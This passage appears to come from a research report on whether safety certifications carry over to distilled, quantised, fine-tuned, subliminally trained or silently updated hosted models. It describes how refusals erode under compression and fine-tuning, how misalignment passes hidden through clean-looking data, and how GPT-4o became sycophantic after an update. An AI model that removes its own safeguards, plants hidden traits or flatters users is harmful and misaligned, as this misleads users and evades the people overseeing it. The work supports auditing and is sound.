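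The first students all started from SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size as SafeLM. Every model in the comparison also had standard safety training. Shang and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over four benchmarks, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems and measured again.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | General ability |
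| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, standard safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Off-policy student of SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| On-policy student of SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

Much of the resistance carried over to the on-policy student, although it started from ordinary weights. Incompetence can't explain its low compliance, because its general ability was much higher than SafeLM's. Before fine-tuning, the two students looked almost equally safe, differing by only 0.15 points. Afterwards, the off-policy student complied three times as often as the on-policy student. Model B, which learned from A's collected answers, is more like the off-policy student.

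The method also worked on larger models from another family, but less well. After the mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for the same model with only standard safety training. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 11.6% and 18.7%.

Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data eliminated the advantage. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the on-policy SmolLM2 student complied with 51.0% of a separate set of harmful questions, compared with 57.4% for the model with standard safety training. When the harmful share was 20% or more, the two did about equally badly. SafeLM was still much safer, complying with 23.2% of the questions when the share was 20%.

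These results come from a single teacher, and it is unclear how general its resistance is. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a filtered model from the project that produced SafeLM and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

Shang and colleagues also tried to transfer ignorance of hazardous biology by distilling a *Deep Ignorance* model into Zephyr 7B, which already had the knowledge. After training on mathematics, the distilled model's accuracy on the biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while the accuracy of a Zephyr model that had undergone RMU unlearning rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

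This seems to conflict with the finding that a student relearns quickly when its starting weights contain the removed knowledge. But Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their students on the removed subject, whereas Shang and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics. The Zephyr result shows resistance to accidental recovery, and fine-tuning on biology papers could easily produce a different result.

### Present behaviour and resistance to modification

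A certificate can make either of two claims about dangerous knowledge. Let S(θ) be the hazardous-knowledge score of a model with weights θ, and let c be the highest acceptable score. A certificate of present behaviour claims that

S(θ) ≤ c.

A certificate of resistance claims that

S(a(θ)) ≤ c for every modification a within a stated budget,

where the budget limits the attacker's data, computing power and access. If candidate and reference have equivalent scores under good tests, that is evidence for extending the claim about present behaviour. It is much weaker evidence for extending the claim about resistance, because the two students in the Korean experiment had almost identical outputs and only one resisted relearning.

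The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then modify the model and the developer can't recall the copies. It also matters if someone might steal the weights. A company that sells fine-tuning through its own servers falls in between, because it can screen the training data and limit the number of steps. Its certificate should state a budget that reflects those controls. Customers can weaken a safeguard without meaning to, as the mathematics and Wikipedia experiments show.

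When users can only send prompts to a fixed model, resistance to fine-tuning matters less, so a filtered model and an unlearned one that score equally low under strong elicitation may pose similar risks. If users can also supply documents or connect a search tool, a model trained with circuit breaking could even be safer than a filtered one, because circuit breaking interfered with the use of supplied information and filtering did not. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could often find the same information directly, which limits the extra harm.

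Relearning tests are still useful for a model behind a fixed interface. Resistance to many kinds of tampering is evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and so that an undiscovered jailbreak is less likely to bring it out. The tests also take fairly little compute. The *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, while training one of the models took over 15,000 processor-hours. An auditor asked to extend a resistance claim could therefore reasonably require a new relearning test on the candidate and a record of its starting weights.

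## Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Modified copies of tested models are very common. A developer tests a model and publishes its weights. Someone else compresses it to run on a cheaper computer, or fine-tunes it for a particular job, checks that it still answers well, and assumes the original safety results still apply. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) retrieved records of 834,963 models from Hugging Face, of which 49,982 had a valid settings file for a low-rank adapter or similar light fine-tuning. Such training uses far too little computing power to reach the legal thresholds for modification described earlier.

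### Why the average can stay level

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, of which there are 16 with 4 bits. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the allowed values are 0.1 apart, so 0.234 becomes 0.2 and no weight moves by more than 0.05. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so its output changes by Σ eᵢxᵢ, where eᵢ is the rounding error in weight i and xᵢ is its input. Many of these errors cancel out, and the rest act like a small amount of noise.

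Quantisation noise rarely matters when a model strongly prefers one answer, but it can change the answer when the choice is close. Accuracy stays almost the same if about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues found this pattern in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), according to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), and Singh's comparisons later showed how common it is.

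On a refusal test, the flips are less likely to cancel. If a share f of results flip at random on a test where the model scores s, the expected change in the score is

f(1 − s) − fs = −f(2s − 1).

If 5% of results flip at random, a model that scores 60% on a knowledge test loses 1 point, while model A, which refuses 97% of harmful requests, loses 4.7 points. Real flips aren't random, because responses to the most blatant requests seldom change. But a model that refuses nearly everything has few failures that could flip to refusals. Refusal also depends mostly on the first few tokens of the answer, so a single changed token can turn a refusal into compliance.

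### When quality held and refusals fell

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether stable quality scores justify skipping safety tests. The study covers six models from four families, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. It compares 45 compressed copies with six baselines, for 51 rows of results. Each baseline was the uncompressed model where Kadadekar had one, and otherwise the most precise copy.

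Two of the three quality measures, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, compare a model's answers with reference texts, and the third scores coherence. The safety tests covered refusals, truthfulness, bias and jailbreaks. Kadadekar labelled a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points.

The copies used AWQ, GPTQ or GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers. The last column of the table gives the largest change in refusals in either direction, as graded by a language model.

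| Format | Copies | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Nine of the 45 copies were hidden dangers, and a tenth copy just missed the quality limit. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The six 4-bit GGUF copies kept their refusals almost intact, so a user learns very little from a label that says only "4-bit". One of the six still failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks.

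In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B lost 68 points on refusals while its BERTScore rose by 8.5, so it would still have passed a quality check. Rounding alone is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the form of its answers probably changed too.

The smaller falls depend on the grader. The 3-bit copy classed as a hidden danger lost 13.6 points on the measure that defined the category, but when a language model graded refusals, no 3-bit copy changed by more than 8.2 points. Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 regrade 11,470 answers and reports that all ten copies stayed in their categories.

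The sample was also small for showing that a copy is safe. The drops in refusal rate for the ten copies are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 answers per model. If the refusal rate is about 90% and we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 90% interval for a difference is ±4.7 points. That is precise enough to establish a drop of 50 points but not to show that a 4-bit GGUF copy is within 3 points of its original. Kadadekar ran no formal equivalence tests and advises anyone who needs to claim equivalence to run one on the copy in question.

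Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways, and in every pairing the relationship was positive for some models and negative for others. This is roughly what we should expect if quality and safety were unrelated, because six signs chosen by coin toss would be mixed 97% of the time (1 − 2/64). That is still a good reason not to use one as a substitute for the other.

### Can a cheaper check find the bad copies?

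Kadadekar built a screening index from changes in how a model words its refusals. It combines four features: how often the model uses its most common opening, how many different openings it uses, how evenly it spreads its refusals among them, and how long the refusals are. Copies with unstable wording go on to full safety testing. The index flagged 22 of the 45 copies, including all ten that were dangerous or nearly so.

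With only ten such copies, the 95% interval for the share the index would catch goes down to 72%. Kadadekar also chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 copies. Recalculating the weights with each copy left out in turn gave the same result, but this did not test the choice of features or the cutoff. Kadadekar therefore recommends recalibrating the index for any new set of models and does not treat a low score as proof of safety. The index also saves less work than it might seem to, because a user would still have to send the copy harmful requests to see how it words its refusals.

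Inspecting the models' activations worked less well. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that is associated with refusing. In every quantised copy Kadadekar examined, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, even when the copy refused far less often. An auditor who checked only that this direction was still there would have passed the worst copies.

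### How general is the damage?

Other evidence on quantisation is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews studies of rounding a finished model and finds them inconclusive, though larger models tend to behave more consistently across methods. Training a model to tolerate rounding damages its safety more often than rounding it afterwards. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that moderate 4-bit quantisation has sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness, and *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantisation step to restore safety that fine-tuning had weakened. The losses Kadadekar reported therefore can't be used to predict the losses in a model of 70 billion parameters.

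It is also unclear whether quantisation has any effect that other small errors in the weights would not. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with random errors of the same size. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* points out that earlier studies, including Kadadekar's, did not do this. The answer matters for designing better methods, but it does not change the risk to someone using a damaged copy.

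Not all such changes are accidental, because an attacker can design a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation.

### Safety loss in public fine-tunes

Whoever fine-tunes a model usually means to change it, and may not be thinking about safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared publicly shared versions of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, with the official instruction-tuned models. In the table, a negative number means the public versions did worse on average.

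| Change in score (points) | Llama, 8 versions | Qwen, 4 versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing harmful requests and resisting attacks | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. On the first measure, the Llama versions ranged from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 6.2. One Qwen version gained 18.5 points but lost 29.7 on answering harmless requests, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in general.

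The sample does not represent public fine-tunes as a whole. Han and Takahashi started with about 2,700 derivatives of four base models and favoured those with good documentation, which may have come from more careful developers. But they deliberately included unsafe versions. One of the eight Llama versions is the base model from before instruction training, not a fine-tune of the official model. It had the largest safety loss, and without it the average loss falls from 4.9 to 3.1 points.

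A version labelled "abliterated", which normally means that someone has removed its refusals, lost only 1.9 points on the combined safety score. This suggests that the score can miss an important change.

The three fine-tunes that lost more than 10 points on safety also lost more than 12 on knowledge and reasoning, whereas most of Kadadekar's dangerous copies kept their general ability. A broad quality check would have caught these fine-tunes, but a company that tested only its own task, such as writing code, could easily have missed the problem.

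As with quantised copies, the refusal direction was a poor guide. Among the Llama versions, its similarity to the official model's refusal direction ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 and was only weakly related to how much their overall scores had fallen.

Han and Takahashi also propose a repair. They find a safety direction in the official model and add a small correction along it to the weights of each fine-tuned version. This raised the average Llama safety score by about 8.5 points without further training. But the repaired version is another new model, so its maker would have to test it again. *SafeTune* (2026) provides tools for finding and repairing such losses but leaves open whether its repairs survive repeated fine-tuning.

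### A card for one checkpoint

The findings in the safety card that Chae and colleagues propose apply "only to this specific release and checkpoint" (a checkpoint is one saved set of weights), so a copy cannot be assumed to be covered. The card requires a new safety evaluation after distillation, merging, alignment retraining or training on additional synthetic data. After any fine-tuning, the developer should at least spot-check the most important safety scenarios, then say which parts of the old card still hold.

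This rule is easy to apply, since nobody has to judge whether a change is large enough to matter. It also shifts the burden of proof to the person who made the change and knows what it was. In Chae and colleagues' survey, about a quarter of the 500 most-downloaded models had no safety-specific information in their documentation, and more popular models were no better documented. Many users would therefore have no original result to reuse.

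The proposal's list of changes that require a new evaluation does not name quantisation, although a separate line says that anyone who redistributes a model must update the card with new evaluations. Kadadekar's results are a good reason to add quantisation to the list. The template also makes benchmark results optional, so the maker of a copy could complete a card without giving the numbers needed to compare the copy with its original.

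Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the burdens of compulsory disclosure can outweigh its benefits, as they often have with consumer privacy notices. They reply that people who build on open models can understand technical information, and that a short, voluntary card is less burdensome than the regulation that might otherwise follow. This answers the complaint about paperwork better than the complaint about testing, which is the larger burden.

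### Certifying a range of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, take the opposite approach and try to prove in advance that certain changes are harmless. They search for a region T around the tested weights such that

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every set of weights θ′ in T.

Here φ measures failure on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over inputs of the kind tested, and δ is the highest acceptable failure rate. In the experiments, φ is one minus accuracy on the earlier task.

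The region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a simple classifier has weights 2 and −1, and a positive score means that a comment is hateful. A comment with input values 1 and 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1. If each weight can move by up to r, the score stays between 1 − 2r and 1 + 2r, so the comment is still classified as hateful as long as r is below 0.5. The method carries these limits through the network for many test examples and looks for the largest box that still guarantees the required accuracy.

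Anyone can then update the model with any data and any training algorithm. If a weight ends up outside its limits, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed value. The result holds for any model within these limits, however it was produced. This is the clearest case of a result validly covering a model made by a different method, but the model must have the same architecture and nearly the same weights, and Model B has neither.

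The proof also allows for the limited number of test examples. With N examples and a 5% chance of error, the worst measured failure rate in the box must be at least √(ln 20 / 2N) below δ. This margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 for 10,000.

The models were tiny by current standards; one was an image classifier with two small convolutional layers and an output layer. For larger networks, including several language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze the network and certified only a small classifier that used its output. They obtained useful guarantees for tasks such as detecting hate speech, but they did not certify the weights of a language model that writes text.

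Scaling up will be difficult because the calculated limits become looser with each layer. Keeping the guarantee in a deep network may require freezing the early layers almost completely. Quantisation, which the experiments did not cover, would be particularly hard because it normally changes weights throughout the network.

The guarantee is only as good as the specification, and an average can hide rare but serious failures. The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of attack. It also can't stop someone who has the weights from changing them beyond the certified limits, but a user can detect this by checking each weight against its limits.

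### The cost of testing and the risk of assuming

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that an evaluation of an open model does not transfer to its derivatives, and that nothing ensures anyone evaluates those derivatives before use. It cites work in which the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was undone for under $200. This shows how bad a copy can be when its maker wants to remove the safeguards. The results of Kadadekar and of Han and Takahashi, which range from severe damage to slight improvement, are more relevant to ordinary copies.

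The person who uploads a copy can test it once for everyone who downloads it, and attach the results to the file's hash. Han and Takahashi's 15 benchmarks contain 12,538 prompts. A small model that writes 1,000 tokens a second can answer them all in about an hour, at 300 tokens per answer. Running the benchmarks on all 49,982 adapters would produce about 627 million answers to grade, but that work can be divided among the uploaders. Testing larger models, running expert trials and testing agents all take more resources.

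A spot-check for large drops in refusals needs far fewer prompts than a test for small ones. If the original refuses 90% of harmful requests and the copy refuses 80%, about 155 prompts per model give an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Showing that a copy is no more than 2 percentage points worse takes about 2,800 prompts per model, even if the two models are equally safe. It would be sensible to spot-check every copy and save the larger test for copies that many people use or whose makers want to claim the original certificate.

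We can reasonably assume that a certification covers a copy only if such losses are very rare, which nobody has shown. None of the 16 GGUF copies with 5 to 8 bits was a hidden danger. But even if we treat them as independent, which is generous because they come from only six models, the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

The original result is more likely to hold for a copy if it concerns what the model can't do. Rounding rarely makes a model more capable, so if the original couldn't help with a biological weapon, a quantised copy probably can't either. A model that has been through unlearning may be an exception, because rounding could erase the small weight changes that suppressed its knowledge. Fine-tuning can add knowledge, so a copy trained on biology papers needs new tests of both what it can do and what it refuses to do.

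## A trait inherited through clean training data

If matching behaviour is weak evidence that two models are equivalent, an auditor could certify the training procedure instead of the individual model. The auditor would inspect the data, approve the recipe (the training methods, their settings and their order) and treat any model made that way as covered. This would suit a developer who makes many models from one pipeline, but it works only if training on harmless data with an approved recipe always produces a harmless model.

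Subliminal learning is a counterexample. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates data unrelated to the trait, and a student model trained on that data acquires the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in a July 2025 preprint and in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026.

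### Owls from numbers

In the best-known experiment, the researchers told a GPT-4.1 model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They filtered out anything that referred to animals, then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026).

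Harmful tendencies can pass to a student in the same way. When the teacher had learned to misbehave, students trained on its numbers sometimes encouraged violence or crime. Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one such answer. The effect persisted when a filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* (2026) reports that, in one control, showing a model the teacher's outputs without training on them had no effect. If the numbers had contained a readable message about owls, the model might have picked it up from the prompt. Shuffling the same numbers across the teacher's answers greatly weakened the transfer of the trait. The trait also did not pass to students built on a different base model, which is why Szablewski and colleagues mixed model families.

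### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of it. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J contain the derivatives of the outputs on the training prompts with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one small training step towards the teacher changes the student's weights by

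δ ≈ η JᵀJ Δ,

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of δ and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Unless the teacher's change has no effect at all on these outputs, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher got its trait from one small step of gradient descent, the student's step also brings it closer to having the trait.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the shared start matters. Suppose the number output is a + b and the fondness for owls is a. Training raised the teacher's a by 1, so its number output also rose by 1. To match that output, a student with the same start has to raise a + b by 1. Gradient descent divides the change equally between the two weights, so the student's fondness for owls rises by 0.5. In a network with a different start, the same weights can have different effects. If the fondness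 for owls there is a − b, the same training leaves it unchanged.

The proof assumes identical starting weights, weight changes small enough that the outputs respond almost linearly, and a single training step. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the derivatives change along the way.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts. They used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher to recognise digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on digits, but it recognised them with 55.3% accuracy on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

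At 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. But when the researchers removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student copied the spare outputs just as well as before. An auditor who checked only how well the student copied those outputs could not have distinguished it from the original student.

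How much of a trait students inherit also depends on their architecture. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. They then trained students, which started from the teachers' initial weights, to copy the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits only. Convolutional students inherited almost none of the confusion, students with a narrow, fully connected network inherited about 41% of it, and students with a simulated quantum network inherited about 95%. Each figure comes from at most five runs, but the gap between the convolutional and quantum students is very large.

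### One recipe, different starting weights

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million parameters, that differed in random starting weights, pre-training data order, or both. They fine-tuned teacher models to prefer an animal, then trained student models on filtered numbers the teachers had generated, and control students on numbers from unbiased models.

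In the table, a student counts as affected if it gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The increases are in percentage points and cover only affected students.

| What teacher and student shared before fine-tuning | Students affected | Median increase | Largest increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
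| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |

The runs covered many settings, so these shares are not rates for ordinary training. The largest effects between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes two students on the same file of numbers, written by a teacher with an unwanted preference. An auditor has read the file and found only numbers. The first student starts from the same pre-trained model as the teacher. The second starts from a model with the same architecture and pre-training data but different random initial weights. A certificate that lists only the fine-tuning recipe and the content of the data would be the same for both. The auditor should expect a large shift in the first student and little or none in the second, based on Tang and colleagues'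 figures. Treating the students the same is most dangerous if the auditor tests the recipe on the second student, finds no shift and certifies the recipe for both.

A procedure certificate therefore has to name the starting weights and the model that wrote the data, because the weights affect what the student picks up from that model. Lee and colleagues' relearning experiments gave a different reason to record the starting weights, which was the knowledge the student already had.

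Starting the teacher and student from different weights reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, as the last row of the table shows. It seems to protect even less in on-policy distillation, where the teacher only supplies probabilities for the student's own text. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model did.

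Part of the transfer has a simpler explanation than subliminal learning. The text contained no animals, but the teacher's probabilities, which were part of the training signal, still covered animal names. When the researchers removed these names from the signal, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia. So an auditor who reads only the text in this kind of training has not inspected all the data.

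### Is the effect an artefact?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the transfer through a single direction in the model's activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and training on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. The trait also failed to transfer for four animals whose directions couldn't change the original model's preferences. Different models represent concepts along different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

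They found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, or when they used plain gradient descent, which doesn't adjust the step size for each weight. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about full fine-tuning in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate rank (a measure of how many numbers an adapter can adjust), and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. If subliminal learning needed such special conditions, a certificate could exclude them.

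Later work suggests that the earlier failures to pass on the trait reflect particular settings more than a general limit. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and used more data. With 250,000 examples, the trait passed at every rank tested, and full fine-tuning nearly matched this as the data approached a million examples. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than using 25,800 different ones twice. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they combined full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. Datasets of the necessary size are realistic, as OLMo's preference data shows.

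Nief and colleagues also found that an inherited trait can depend on the system prompt. They trained one student with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. With the default prompt of Qwen, the model it was built on, 0.9% did. An auditor who tested only with the default prompt would have missed the trait.

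A trait can also be present before it shows up in sampled answers. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never output "cat" for the first thousand training steps, although the word's probability was rising throughout. An auditor with access to token probabilities could have detected the trait early.

It is still unclear what in the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher works much like a random network when it writes the data, so only a closely matched student can recover the same bias from the output. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, and this kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. For some models, counting how often each number appears might therefore show that the data is unusual,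 though not that the trait concerns elephants.

### Training on model-generated data today

The traits in most of these experiments are simple. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for research on more complex traits. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes the effect as brittle because changing any one of many variables can remove it. Nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a given training run will pass on.

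Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied a setting closer to commercial practice. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give harmful advice or other bad answers, then used them to teach student models on harmless prompts. The students started from the same well-behaved model as their teachers. Misalignment passed to students through ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and more strongly through on-policy distillation. An aligned teacher could also restore good behaviour in a misaligned student.

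The researchers then kept the teacher fixed and changed the data. The data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most. They conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the data's content. They also cite work on production training, in which some models had learned to exploit flaws in their reward system. Filtering out the episodes of cheating did not remove the resulting misalignment.

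The risk of inheriting a trait depends on how a company uses model-written data. Model B started from different weights than A and learned from A's collected answers, and the classic effect is weakest under those conditions. A developer has much more reason to worry if it uses one version of A to write training data for the next and starts both from the same pre-trained weights. That developer may also have the best records of how A was made, which would normally count in its favour under a recipe certificate.

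### What a procedure certificate should record

The record of where training data came from has to include the teacher model. Chae and colleagues' term "hidden heritage" fits this problem because the teacher's influence may leave no visible sign in the data. The certificate should identify the teacher's exact weights and system prompt, and cite any audit of that model. It should also state whether the student learned from the teacher's text, its probabilities or both.

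A teacher's test results don't fully determine what it passes on to a student. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to give some teachers a preference. When the statements about the preference came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about equally biased but passed on substantially less of the bias. The record should therefore also include how the teacher itself was made.

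Provenance also has to cover how the data was selected. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used uniformly random numbers that no teacher had written. They estimated how much each number would push a model towards naming a chosen animal, then left some of the numbers out of the training signal. This alone changed the model's stated preference. The numbers that worked best differed even between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds or data orders. The work is preliminary, but it means that an accurate label of "random numbers" would not rule out a planted preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method, in which researchers score existing preference data by how well it agrees with a biased teacher and train on a selection. Feng used this method to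 give a small OLMo model a preference for owls.

Records of starting weights can also be wrong. While preparing their experiments, Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, so they had to train two new models themselves. A hash of the initial weights would have let anyone check this.

Testing the student's behaviour may not be enough, even though every inherited trait in these experiments eventually showed up in behaviour, because the researchers knew which trait to look for. An auditor of a real model has to choose the questions and system prompts, and the wolf example shows how much the result can depend on that choice. Knowing the model's provenance narrows the search. If the teacher has a known tendency to deceive users, the auditor can test the student for deception under the prompts used in its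 training.

Even with complete records, it wouldn't be safe to certify the recipe alone. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers affected transfer much more than the seeds used in training. Two datasets from the same teacher, prompt and filter can therefore give one student a strong preference and another a weak one, even when both students start from identical weights. A certificate covering every dataset the recipe might generate would need evidence from several of them, and each finished model would still need its own tests.

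## Hosted models that change under one name

Tests on a finished model protect its users only if they are using the model that the auditor tested. Most people don't have a model's weights and instead send requests to an endpoint, an internet address where a provider runs a model under a public name. The provider can change the model there without changing the name. So before asking whether a result extends from A to B, an auditor has to know which model was tested and whether the endpoint still runs it.

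Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. A name is stable for a given period and group of users if it always leads to the same configuration. A claim is bound only if its name is stable wherever people rely on the claim. They describe three situations in which people reuse results and need referential stability.

When a hosted model can change under the same name, a researcher who repeats a published test can't tell why the results differ. If the model refused 97% of harmful requests in March and 90% in May, the first result may have been wrong, the two methods may have differed, or the model may have changed. A regulator also can't tell whether a certificate based on a pre-release audit still holds. The regulator must either pay for new audits on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system.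 The same name may also be used when a second company hosts the model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models, and that company may have compressed the weights, added a system prompt or removed a filter.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

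Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and then the old model again. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. Even a correct measurement of GPT-4o's sycophancy on 20 April applied to a model that ChatGPT users no longer reached on the 26th.

An auditor who noticed the swap and repeated OpenAI's launch checks would still have passed the new version. It did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

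### What the provider's own identifier shows

OpenAI offers dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which are supposed to stay fixed. Some of its responses include a field called system_fingerprint, which identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account with the same settings each time, so the variation in fingerprints came from OpenAI's side.

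| Model name, most stable first | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Suppose an auditor and a user each sent a request at a random moment in those two months. The chance that the requests' fingerprints matched is the sum of the squared shares, which can't exceed the largest share. Even for the most stable name, then, the fingerprints would have matched less than a fifth of the time.

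A changed fingerprint shows that the configuration changed, but it doesn't show that the model's safety did. The new value could reflect a different graphics processor or a software update with no noticeable effect on the answers. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers, so an unchanged value wouldn't prove that the filters had stayed the same. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

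Changes to the servers can still matter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Outsiders can't tell such faults from harmless maintenance by the identifier, so they have to look at the answers.

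### Comparing a hosted model with known weights

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run the model locally and compare its outputs with an endpoint's. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this comparison as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two samples come from the same distribution.

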